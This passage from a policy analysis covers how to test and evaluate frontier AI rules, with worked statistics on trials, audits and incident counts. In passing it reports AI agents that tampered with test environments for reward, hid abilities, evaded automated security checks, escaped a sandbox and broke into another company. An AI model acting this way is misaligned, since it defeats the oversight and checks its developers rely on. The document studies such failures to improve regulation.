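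The organisers should also include some models with no flaw. A team that knows something is wrong will keep searching until it finds a candidate, and a rule that gave auditors more access might mainly produce more false alarms. For each level of access, the organisers would then report the share of flaws found, the number of false alarms and the hours spent.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. A later study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), applies the format to a harder case, in which a model conceals its abilities. The Next Web reports that METR and Redwood Research found that, in the OpenAI incident, the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans. If future models behave the same way, an exercise that relied on automated tools could underestimate auditors who read the transcripts. Organisers should vary both how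 well the flaw is hidden and how much the auditors can see.

### Matched training runs

Some rules would govern how a company trains its models, for example by requiring developers to find and remove training episodes in which a model earned a reward by tampering with its test environment. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced it. The company says this may have contributed to the later behaviour. This is uncertain because there was no second model, trained without those rewards, to compare with the first.

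Researchers could test a proposed rule with a matched training run. They would train two identical copies of a model on the same tasks with the same amount of computing power, but apply the rule to only one. They would then give both copies the same tests in a secure setting and count how often each breaks the limits it was given. For investigating incidents, METR has suggested a version of this method in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

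One pair of copies is not enough, because training involves chance, such as the order in which a model sees its tasks, and two copies can turn out differently even under identical rules. Giving each copy thousands of tests measures the difference between them very precisely but does not show whether the rule or chance caused it. If the rule had no effect, the copy trained under it would still come out ahead in every pair about once in eight attempts with three pairs, and about once in 32 with five.

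Five pairs of frontier models would cost far too much, so researchers would have to use smaller ones. Small models may be unable to cheat in the ways that matter, and a practice that works on them could fail on a model capable of hiding its cheating. Researchers can partly check for this by repeating the experiment with models of several sizes. If the benefit shrinks as the models grow, a rule-maker should not assume that frontier models will show it.

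Rules about testing are easier to try because they need no new training. In the test that the agents were taking, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. This suggests that agents are more likely to look for a forbidden route when they cannot finish a task and have no accepted way to give up. A rule could require developers to let agents report a task as impossible without losing reward. Researchers could run the same model on the same tasks with and without that option and count the violations. It would also be worth counting the solvable tasks that agents abandoned, since developers would object that the rule leads agents to give up on them.

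The people running these experiments all want the practice to work. A research team will filter training data carefully and check the results, but a company that must do the same by law, with a release date approaching, may do the minimum that satisfies an auditor. A rule-maker should therefore expect less from the rule than the experiments achieved.

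## Comparing rules already in force

Once a rule is in force, a review body can study all the companies that have to obey it, including those that would never join an experiment. It can record how quickly they report incidents and what their auditors find. But it cannot observe what the same companies would have done in the same months under a different rule. Researchers usually have to compare them with other companies, or with themselves at another time, and a poor comparison can make a useless rule look good or a good one look harmful.

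### Why simple comparisons mislead

People have argued for decades about whether the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) helps by inspecting dangerous workplaces. Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, explained to a House subcommittee why simple comparisons of injury rates could not settle the argument. Inspectors often go where someone has just been hurt or has complained, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, and inspections can appear to increase injuries. Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit can make inspections look too effective. Injury rates usually drop soon after a sharp rise, so the comparison may attribute a recovery to the inspection when it might have happened anyway.

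A regulator could easily make the second mistake with AI. If it had sent auditors to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, it would probably have seen fewer breaches there the next year even if the audits had no effect, because such events are rare and the company had its own reasons to tighten security.

Voluntary rules add another bias. OSHA runs a recognition scheme for safe workplaces, the Voluntary Protection Programs, and reports that members have injury rates far below their industry's average. Levine points out that a below-average rate is a condition of joining. He imagines 100 average firms adopting the scheme's methods and supposes that the methods have no effect. Two years later, some firms have fewer injuries by luck. Only those firms can join, so all the members appear to have improved. A comparison of companies that signed the White House accord with companies that refused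 would be open to a similar objection, since more careful companies may have been more willing to sign.

### Four designs

**Random assignment** uses a lottery to choose which companies come under the new rule. With enough companies, those under the rule and those outside it will be alike on average, even in things nobody can measure, such as how seriously managers take safety.

A **staggered introduction** eventually applies a rule to every company but starts with some earlier than others, ideally in an order drawn by lot. The companies still waiting are the comparison group. Illinois, for example, could have started its yearly audits with half of the developers in 2028 and the other half in 2029. That would have given it one year of clean comparison, or less if the second half began preparing early.

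Often nobody has drawn lots, and researchers fall back on a **before-and-after comparison with a control group**. They measure how much the companies under the rule changed and subtract how much similar companies outside it changed over the same period. Statisticians call this difference-in-differences:

effect = (covered companies after − covered companies before) − (other companies after − other companies before)

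Suppose covered developers used to take 20 days to report an incident and now take 8, while other developers went from 22 days to 16. The estimated effect of the rule is (8 − 20) − (16 − 22), or −6 days. Without the control group, the full 12-day drop would have been attributed to the rule.

The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to. *Randomizing Law* (Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, 2011) describes how this method suggested that classroom flip charts raised test scores in Kenya, while a randomised trial of the charts found no effect. Schools that chose to buy flip charts probably differed from the others in ways the data did not capture.

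A **threshold comparison** looks at cases just above and just below the often arbitrary line at which a rule begins to apply. A company with $510 million in revenue may be much like one with $490 million, but only the first has to obey California's law, so a sudden difference at the line probably comes from the law. Abramowicz and colleagues give the example of American phone companies making calls free after 9 p.m. Drivers' call volumes jumped at that minute, but accidents did not. Politicians still went on calling phone use as dangerous as drunk driving, Abramowicz and colleagues add, so a good design does not guarantee that anyone will act on the result. The method also measures a rule's effect only near the line. A rule that has no effect on a company with $510 million in revenue might still matter a great deal for one with $50 billion.

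### Who picks and pays the auditor in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial of a different arrangement. It covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them under the new arrangement, which changed four things:

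- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants in the control group reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit cost.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' pollution readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched those of the colleges, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

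Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of control plants without the auditors' knowledge. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 73 percent of these plants between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself, while the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. The auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, but the colleges found 59 percent. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit.

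The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported higher pollution at the plants they had been assigned by lot, so the improvement cannot come only from better auditors joining the new scheme. In a survey about six months after the last audits, the plants' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut back. Those plants had reason to cut back, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst violations and had disconnected the water or power of roughly one plant in ten during the year before the trial.

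The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because repeated readings give an auditor little reason to be honest if a reputation for leniency still wins the next contract. Some cheating also continued under the new scheme, where 39 percent of the particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14 percent when the colleges took the measurements.

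The rules now competing in the United States mostly let AI companies choose their own auditors, which is the arrangement Gujarat changed. The FRONTIER Act would ban fees that depend on the result, but the developer would still hire the auditor. Companies in the White House accord also pick their own. Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing and what the public learns. The Gujarat result is a good reason to test a different arrangement, but it doesn't prove that one would work as well in AI. A second team can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney ten days later, whereas an AI audit often ends in a judgement about whether a safeguard is good enough. Checking that judgement would take a second full audit, or a test with flaws planted in advance so that the right answer is known.

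Plants in the trial cleaned up because they expected penalties. This suggests that an equally honest audit might have a smaller effect in a state where the regulator cannot act on it.

### Workplace inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012), the journal article behind Levine's testimony, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that Cal/OSHA had not chosen. Relative to this control group, injuries fell by 9.4 percent (with a confidence interval of about 2 to 18 percent) and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. Levine reports evidence that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years.

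The researchers used workers' compensation claims, not the injury logs that companies keep for OSHA, to count injuries. Inspectors often find those logs incomplete and order companies to fill them in, which could make inspections seem to cause injuries. Counts of AI incident reports have the same defect, because they can rise when reporting improves even if incidents do not increase.

The finding of "no detectable job loss" rests on an estimated 2.7 percent rise in employment. The data were compatible with a fall of only about half a percent, so a serious loss of jobs is unlikely. The estimate for sales was close to zero, but the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 8.4 percent to a rise of 8.8 percent. A review body should publish both ends of such a range when it tells a legislature that a rule had no measurable cost.

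Levine calls randomisation the "gold standard" of evaluation, but this study falls somewhat short of it. The Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review with the same title as the study, reports that the researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the draw. They therefore had to build a control group from uninspected firms of the same kind in the same region, some of which may have been drawn but not inspected. The department rated the causal evidence "moderate", but noted that the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. An AI agency that draws lots could avoid this problem by keeping a list of everyone in the draw.

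A later study by the same three researchers covered 13,251 workplaces, using the records of a federal inspection lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports 3 percent fewer serious injuries at the workplaces chosen. A gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. However, inspectors reached only about 80 percent of the chosen workplaces within four years, and they visited about a quarter of the others during the following three, which makes the measured difference between the groups smaller. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, put the effect of an inspection at 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years. A legislature deciding whether to fund a programme needs the lower figure,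 which describes the effect of the lottery as OSHA ran it, while an official deciding where to send an inspector needs the higher one, which describes the effect of a visit.

### Six developers

Workplace regulators can compare hundreds or thousands of sites. A law on frontier AI might cover six companies.

Suppose a lottery puts three of the six companies under a new reporting rule, and the body then ranks all six by how well they do afterwards. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six (6 × 5 × 4 divided by 3 × 2 × 1), and the lottery is equally likely to produce any of them. If the rule makes no difference, the three best performers will all fall under it by luck one time in 20. That gives a p-value of 0.05, which is the chance of a result at least this strong if the rule does nothing. The reasoning goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. As Abramowicz and colleagues recount,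 he imagined giving eight cups of tea in random order to a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had been poured first.

When six developers are split evenly between an old rule and a new one, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05, the usual cutoff for taking a finding seriously. If the third-best performer is in the old-rule group and the fourth-best is in the new, the p-value doubles to 0.10. It also doubles if the body did not state in advance which direction it expected, because it must then count the opposite result too. A rule that greatly helped two of its three companies would probably miss the cutoff.

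| Who comes under the new rule | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One developer of six | 6 | 0.17 |
| Three of six | 20 | 0.05 |
| Four of eight | 70 | 0.014 |
| Five of ten | 252 | 0.004 |
| Two of every four releases, at each of six developers | 46,656 | 0.00002 |

As with the matched training runs, collecting more data from each company does not help, because the lottery would still have only 20 possible outcomes. Drawing lots again in the second year would raise the number to 400, but the first year's rule would still affect how companies behave in the second. A company that has hired a night shift to meet a three-day deadline is unlikely to dismiss it when the next draw gives it fifteen days.

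All these figures depend on being able to rank the six companies, which is impossible if the outcome is serious harm and none occurs at any company.

### One set of practices for every law

From January 2027, a large developer will have to report incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. One reporting process is simpler than two, so many developers will probably prepare every report to the New York deadline. California would then also receive reports within three days. Someone comparing the two states would find no difference in reporting times and might conclude that New York's shorter limit had no effect, when it had sped up reporting in both.

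Statisticians call this a spillover. Abramowicz and colleagues expect the same in securities law, where a company under relaxed disclosure rules might still disclose as much as its competitors, making the stricter rules look less effective than they are. Researchers sometimes deal with spillovers by assigning treatments to whole areas instead of individuals. Trials of deworming drugs had underestimated the benefit because untreated children near the treated ones also became healthier, and assigning the drugs by area largely solved the problem. This approach would not work for frontier AI rules, because the same few companies sell much the same models in every state.

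The body could check whether large developers all start reporting incidents faster when New York's law takes effect. But if they all change at once, there is no control group, and anything else that happened that winter could explain the change. Smaller developers outside both laws are a possible comparison, though they have different kinds of incidents and don't have to report them.

Comparing companies just above and just below a threshold can mislead when companies can choose which side they fall on. A developer planning a training run of just over 10²⁶ operations can stop just under that number, and a company nearing a revenue threshold can move income to an affiliate or delay a contract. The companies just above the threshold would then be those that could not avoid the rule or did not mind it, and they would no longer resemble those just below. An unusual number of companies just under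 a threshold suggests this is happening, and a review body can check for it. With so few frontier developers, though, there may be no company close to the threshold on either side.

The quantity a threshold measures can also become a poor guide to a model's ability. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that many compute thresholds predate "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from further training after the main run, and would not have covered some models that were plainly at the frontier. He proposes regulating companies instead of models, which would make the rules more durable but leave the review body even fewer units to compare, since one company trains many models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by California's governor, call thresholds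 often imperfect but necessary and want lawmakers to be able to change them. A review body could study the effects of each change. If Congress raised a spending threshold, for instance, the body could track which safety practices the newly exempt companies dropped.

### Drawing lots for audits and releases

The last row of the table shows a way around the small number of developers. A lottery can assign rules to units smaller than a company, such as individual audits, auditors or model releases. Suppose each of six developers releases four models or major updates in a year. A lottery picks two of each developer's four releases for a six-week audit, and the other two get a two-week audit. Each developer's releases are then compared with one another, so differences between cautious and careless developers no longer distort the result.

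Random assignment would suit several of the rules now in dispute. Illinois could use part of its audit programme to repeat the Gujarat trial. For half of the releases, auditors would be chosen by lottery and paid from a common fund, while developers would choose the auditors for the rest. A second team would then re-examine a sample from each half, and the review body would compare how many serious problems the first auditors had missed. A regulator that receives more near-miss reports than its staff can investigate could choose by lottery which ones get a full inquiry, then check whether the failures it investigated recur less often than the others.

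Other rules apply to the whole company, such as those on whistleblower protection, board committees and published safety frameworks. A developer can't follow them for one model and not the next, so assigning them to releases by lottery can't test their effects.

They can also miss the main benefit of a rule they do test. If developers don't know which releases will get the long audit, they may prepare every release for it. All four releases would become safer, and the comparison would show no difference between them. Levine acknowledges a similar gap in the California study, which could not measure how the threat of inspection affected workplaces that inspectors never visited. Lessons from one audit can also carry over to later releases. Engineers who learn from a long audit in March that their monitoring has a hole will probably fix it for the June release, whichever audit that release gets.

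The very small p-value in the table's last row also needs care because it applies only to these six developers in this period. Adding releases makes the body more certain about them, but gives no information about a seventh company that enters the market with a different culture, or about how a rule affects a company's decision to train a model at all.

A body could reduce some of these problems by comparing both releases and companies. It might randomly choose how deeply to audit each release, and stagger the dates on which companies become subject to audits. The comparison between companies would be statistically weak, but it would include the deterrent effect that the comparison between releases leaves out.

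### The case for randomising law

Few lawmakers test new laws with randomised trials, though they often call them "experiments". Abramowicz and colleagues, who are law professors, argue that governments should run such trials routinely. They want agencies to publish a "randomization impact statement" with each new regulation, presenting the results of a randomised trial or explaining why there was none. They model this statement on the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already have to write. A 2003 Medicare law provides a precedent by requiring randomised trials of programmes for managing chronic illness.

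Part of their argument is political. Two legislators who disagree about whether a shorter deadline works should both welcome a trial, because each expects the result to support their view. They could even write the outcome into the law, so that the three-day deadline becomes permanent if it beats the fifteen-day one by an agreed margin and otherwise lapses. A legislator who refuses such an offer may have objections unrelated to the evidence.

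A trial also limits what a partisan analyst can do with the data, because the lottery fixes the comparison group before anyone sees a result. In an ordinary study, researchers choose the comparison group after the fact, and different choices can give different results. *Randomizing Law* cites the dispute over whether the death penalty deters murder. One study found signs of deterrence in the homicide rates of states that changed their laws, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when two critics added states that had not changed theirs.

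The paper recommends starting with small, well-defined groups, because it is cheaper to tell every company on a stock exchange which rule applies to it than to tell a whole population. This advice is hard to apply to frontier AI because, although the developers are easy to notify, there are too few of them for a company-level trial to show much. Trials are also temporary, and a developer may decide that a two-year rule is not worth reorganising for.

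The usual complaint about legal lotteries is that they are unfair, because two competitors in the same position would have different duties as the result of a draw. A developer whose audit takes six weeks may lose customers to one whose audit takes two. The public also has a complaint, since users of the lightly audited model did not consent to being in the control group.

*Randomizing Law* argues that if a government may impose a rule on everyone, it may impose it on a randomly chosen few, and that the information gained is a reason to do so. It distinguishes this from medical trials, where consent protects a patient's body and the state could not force the drug on the whole population either. The argument is reasonable for reporting deadlines or audit schedules. It is weaker if lawmakers already have good reason to think that one of the rules prevents serious harm, because random assignment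 would then withhold protection from some people to confirm what lawmakers already believe.

The objection is weakest where an agency lacks the staff to check everyone. Someone has to choose whom to inspect, and a lottery is at least as fair as an official's choice and harder to corrupt. Random audits of releases would therefore be easy to defend. For duties that apply to the whole company, a staggered start is better, because every developer ends up under the same rule and the unequal treatment lasts about a year. In both cases, the law should allow a lottery only between options that the legislature would accept for everyone. It should also let the regulator stop the trial if one group has a serious incident that the other rule would probably have prevented.

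Bommasani and colleagues think the science of AI is too immature to rely on randomised trials as medicine does, so they also accept simulations and historical cases as evidence. They recommend policies that generate evidence for later decisions. One such policy is a lottery built into an audit programme, which costs little if the state will pay for the audits anyway.

### Competing private rule sets

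Rules can also vary because companies choose among them. Under Ball's proposal, the government would authorise several private bodies, each with its own technical standards and ways of checking compliance. A developer could opt in to one. If that body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing its models. The bodies would compete with one another and with existing law, which would still apply to developers that stayed out. Ball takes no position on which approach is best and wants them tested at the same time. He is a fellow at Fathom, which promotes private verification of AI.

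Letting developers opt in to a private body's rules in exchange for some protection from lawsuits would allow a review body to compare different rules in the same country at the same time, which is hard to arrange any other way. But developers would not choose at random. If the most careful ones joined the strictest private body, its members would have good records whatever its rules did. Developers that opted in would also have less fear of being sued, so comparing them with developers outside the scheme would measure the effects of the new rules and the lawsuit protection together.

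The greater danger is that developers will pick the least demanding body. Under Gujarat's old system, plants could choose their auditors, and an audit firm could win customers by being known as lenient. Competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements. Private AI bodies that depend on certification fees would face similar pressure. Ball writes that his proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom by regulators and industry. The Gujarat trial suggests that the most important safeguards would be paying the private bodies from a public fund and having government inspectors recheck a random sample of their certificates without warning. A ban on switching bodies soon after a bad finding would also help.

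Competition for places in a private body would produce good evidence about its rules if a lottery filled the places. *Randomizing Law* describes a study of school lotteries in which pupils who won a place at their chosen school did better than pupils who never applied, but no better than those who applied and lost. The winners' advantage therefore came from motivation rather than the school. If eight developers applied to a private body with room for four, the lottery's losers would be a fair comparison group because they had wanted the same rules, although this industry would probably produce fewer than eight applicants.

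California's SB 813 will create a weaker version of this situation, because from 2028 some companies may choose to be assessed by an IVO and others won't. Comparing the two groups would repeat the mistake made with OSHA's recognition scheme, unless researchers also tracked developers that sought an assessment and did not get a good one.

### What the first AI laws have changed

There appears to be no published estimate of what SB 53 or the EU Code of Practice has changed, although small or unpublished studies may exist. Both are still new, so the lack of studies is not evidence that the rules have failed.

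The first obstacle to a study of SB 53 would be the lack of official incident reports from before 2026, because California's record of incidents began with the duty to report them. The workplace researchers avoided this problem by using insurance claims, which existed before and after each inspection. The nearest equivalent in AI is the developers' own security logs. A review body with legal access could request the logs from 2025, apply the state's definition of a critical safety incident to both 2025 and 2026, and measure how long the developer took to notice incidents and act on them in each year.

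Even then, the body would have trouble separating causes. In 2026 the same developers came under SB 53, dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach and, in several cases, signed the White House accord. Any of these could explain a stricter approach to monitoring by the end of the year. Some duties may also have had little effect because companies were already meeting them. The twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were voluntary, and counting how many companies publish a framework would mean crediting California's law with some that predate it. The body would learn more by scoring the same companies' frameworks before and after the law and comparing the commitments in them.

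Illinois offers a better opportunity because its required audits do not begin until 2028. A review body set up in 2027 could commission a few audits that year, using the methods Illinois plans to require, and keep the results as a baseline. It could also ask the state to randomize the order in which developers are first audited. Both steps would have to happen before the requirement takes effect.

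## Why counts of serious harm rarely settle the matter

Comparing rules by the number of serious incidents per developer per year is difficult because these incidents are rare, companies report them unevenly, laws define them differently, and the models change from one year to the next. It is still the obvious outcome measure, since preventing serious incidents is the main reason to have the rules.

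### What a clean record proves

Suppose six developers go two years without a catastrophe. That is 12 developer-years with no events, and a minister might announce that the rules are working. To see how much the zero proves, assume that catastrophes happen independently of one another, at a constant rate of r per developer-year, and that nobody could miss one. The chance of seeing none in n developer-years is then e^(−rn). The highest rate still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that would produce a clean run only 5 percent of the time:

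e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = 2.996 and r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 12 developer-years, it gives an upper limit of 3/12, or 0.25 catastrophes per developer per year. The clean record is therefore compatible with one catastrophe per developer every four years, or three every two years across the six companies. If three developers had worked under each of two rules, each rule would have only six developer-years of data and a limit of 0.5. The six companies would need 50 clean years to bring the limit for the whole group down to one catastrophe per hundred developer-years.

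A record with no catastrophes can still refute an extreme claim. If catastrophes happened on average once per developer per year, the chance of seeing none in 12 developer-years would be about six in a million.

### How long it takes to detect a halved rate

The body could count less severe incidents, which happen more often. Suppose half the industry works under an old rule and half under a new one, with equal exposure, and the new rule halves the incident rate. On average, one incident in three would then occur under the new rule, compared with one in two if the rules were equally good. The body therefore has to distinguish a share of one-third from a share of one-half.

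The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Those choices put the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 into the standard formula for the total number of incidents:

N = [(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(1/3 × 2/3)) ÷ (1/2 − 1/3)]² ≈ 68

The body would need about 68 incidents in all, roughly 45 under the old rule and 23 under the new one. If the two halves together produced three a year, collecting them would take about 23 years. The formula is an approximation, and an exact test would need a few more incidents.

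If a rule cut the rate of incidents by nine-tenths, detecting the change would take only about nine incidents, or three years, while detecting a cut of a quarter would take about 380, or more than a century. A count can therefore reveal a very large effect fairly soon, but most rules will have smaller effects.

These figures also assume that incidents are independent. If every underlying fault produced four incidents before anyone repaired it, the body would need 68 faults, or 272 incidents. Clusters like this are likely in AI because many copies of one model can fail in the same way in the same week.

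### Uneven reporting

The body never sees the true number of incidents, only the ones that somebody reports:

reported incidents = true incidents × chance of reporting

Suppose 20 serious incidents occur under one rule and developers report 25 percent of them, so the record contains 5. Under a better rule only 10 occur, but developers report 80 percent, so the record contains 8. The better rule appears 60 percent worse even though it halved the number of incidents. In general, a rule that halves the number of incidents will look harmful if it more than doubles the chance that each one is reported. This is a serious problem for judging laws such as SB 53, which aim to make companies more open.

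Small changes in reporting practice can have this effect because a harm must pass several filters before it is counted. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six between a harm and an entry in a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and pass that record to a person who reports it. The report must then reach the database and be accepted as within its scope. If 80 percent of incidents passed each filter, 26 percent would be entered in the database. If 90 percent passed each one, 53 percent would. With that improvement in reporting, the count would stay about the same even if the harm halved.

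California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, offers a rare estimate of the gap at one developer. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators about more than 80. If both figures are right, the public had heard of at most about a third. No court has tested the allegations, and the larger figure does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded.

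California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, which would further lower the chance of reporting. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

That reply identifies a weakness in comparing companies by disclosed incidents, though it does not answer the allegations. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The article notes that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI did not mean that nothing had happened there. Meta has since disclosed incidents of its own. A ranking made in July would have placed the two companies that had disclosed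 failures below all those that had not.

### What counts as an incident

The earlier replay of the Hugging Face breach assumed that California's SB 53 covered it. But Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. On that reading, California would never have received a report.

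Counts of serious harm depend on how the law defines an incident. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), SB 53 treats the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the National Law Review lists a fourth category for models that deceive their developer to get around safety controls. The U.S. House bill has the same four categories but does not require injury for the first two, and it does not define "loss of control". If each of the 80 losses of control in California's complaint fit that term, OpenAI could have more than 80 incidents under the federal bill and none under the state law.

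The table applies three definitions to four events. It assumes that the models are large enough to fall under each law.

| Event | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act with Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Yes | Yes, under the Code |
| Agents escape a test and break into another company, and nobody is hurt | No, according to state officials | Probably, as a loss of control | Possibly, if a model involved was on the EU market |
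| A model under its developer's control gives advice that leads to one death | No | No | Yes |
| A model acting without human oversight carries out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row differs because Article 3 of the EU AI Act counts any incident that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. California and the federal bill set much higher thresholds for catastrophic risk, requiring a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Five separate attacks that each did $300 million in property damage would not qualify, although together they would do more damage than one that did $1.1 billion. A review body has to work from the statute rather than a summary. For example, a California State Assembly analysis gives the first threshold as more than 50 deaths, which would leave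 out an incident with ten deaths and 60 serious injuries.

The American definitions also differ from each other. California's covers expert help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Luskin, 2025, *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*), and the federal bill adds cyber weapons. If a model helped a criminal write malware that caused $2 billion in damage, this could count as a catastrophe under the bill but not under the state law, which covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

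A definition must also specify what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face breach involved about 700 agents, and IBTimes UK reports that the company's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions. The breach could be one incident, 700 or 17,600. The sensible unit is probably one failure of safeguards, lasting from the first unauthorised act until somebody contains it. But then a brief escape that harms nobody counts the same as a breach that closes a hospital, so the body should also publish the severity of each incident.

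Definitions also change over time. OpenAI has asked California to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). If the legislature made containment failures in training and testing reportable, the official count would jump the next year even if developers had become safer.

### What to divide by

Ten incidents in a year when developers ran a few thousand agents are more worrying than ten in a year when they ran millions. The body therefore has to divide the number of incidents by some measure of exposure, and the choice of measure can reverse the result. In the invented example below, incidents rise from 6 to 12. An agent-hour is one AI agent working for one hour.

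| Divide by | Year one | Year two | Change in the incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 | 6 | Up 100% |
| Releases | 20 | 24 | Up 67% |
| Users | 400 million | 1 billion | Down 20% |
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 50 million | Down 60% |

No single rate suits every purpose. The number of users is a reasonable denominator for judging a rule about public products, but it is irrelevant to the research model behind the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never released it. For rules on training and testing, agent-hours come closer to measuring the real exposure. But some agent-hours carry more risk than others, since an agent looking for security flaws can do more harm in an hour than one sorting receipts. A developer could also lower its rate by running many harmless tasks.

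Dividing the number of incidents by the number of tests can hide a benefit. If a rule leads developers to run fewer dangerous tests, incidents may fall by half while the rate per test stays the same. Whether that is a success depends on what developers would have learned from the tests they didn't run. The review body should publish both the total number of incidents and a rate it defined before seeing the data.

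Turning a count of incidents into a rate will require legal access to data on how much the developer used the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's list of what a Californian incident report must contain includes the nature and date of the incident and whether it was associated with a frontier model, but not this usage data.

### Last year's models

An incident rate describes the models that were running during the period it covers, so it becomes outdated, as Kalkar and colleagues say one-off checks do. Twelve developer-years without an incident, with models that could not break into other companies' servers, provide little evidence about models that can.

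The body thus has to choose between too little evidence and old evidence. Over the 23 years needed to detect a halved rate, developers would replace their models many times. If the body used only the last two years of data, at three incidents a year, it would have six incidents. The result would pass the usual 5 percent significance test only if all six occurred under the same rule. A rule that truly halved the rate would produce that result about one time in eleven.

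Newer models may also be better at hiding what they do, so a fall in recorded incidents could mean either that safeguards have improved or that monitoring has not kept up.

### The data available in late 2026

California still has no official count of serious frontier AI incidents. The state's portal accepts confidential reports from developers and the public, but the page describing it, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no total. The state's first annual report, due in January, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Without developers' names, outsiders could not calculate a rate for each company.

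A low number in that report would be hard to interpret. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, Mission Local reports. Even if every developer complied, the number would leave out breaches that injured nobody. The California Legislature also encouraged developers to report incidents with models below the frontier threshold, without requiring it, so the number could include some voluntary reports and make conscientious companies look worse for filing them.

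In the EU, the AI Office receives reports of serious incidents involving the largest general-purpose models, but no public total appears to exist.

Public databases hold far more cases, but most concern ordinary AI products rather than failures of frontier safeguards. The databases depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large companies in the English-speaking world. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examined 1,901 incidents to see whether companies had disclosed the relevant risks to investors. It covers only companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so it excludes OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

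*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children from three repositories: the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's collection. Slow harms, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single reportable event, so they are harder to find than sudden and legally visible events. The repositories may also record related events separately, so the total counts reports and could include the same failure more than once.

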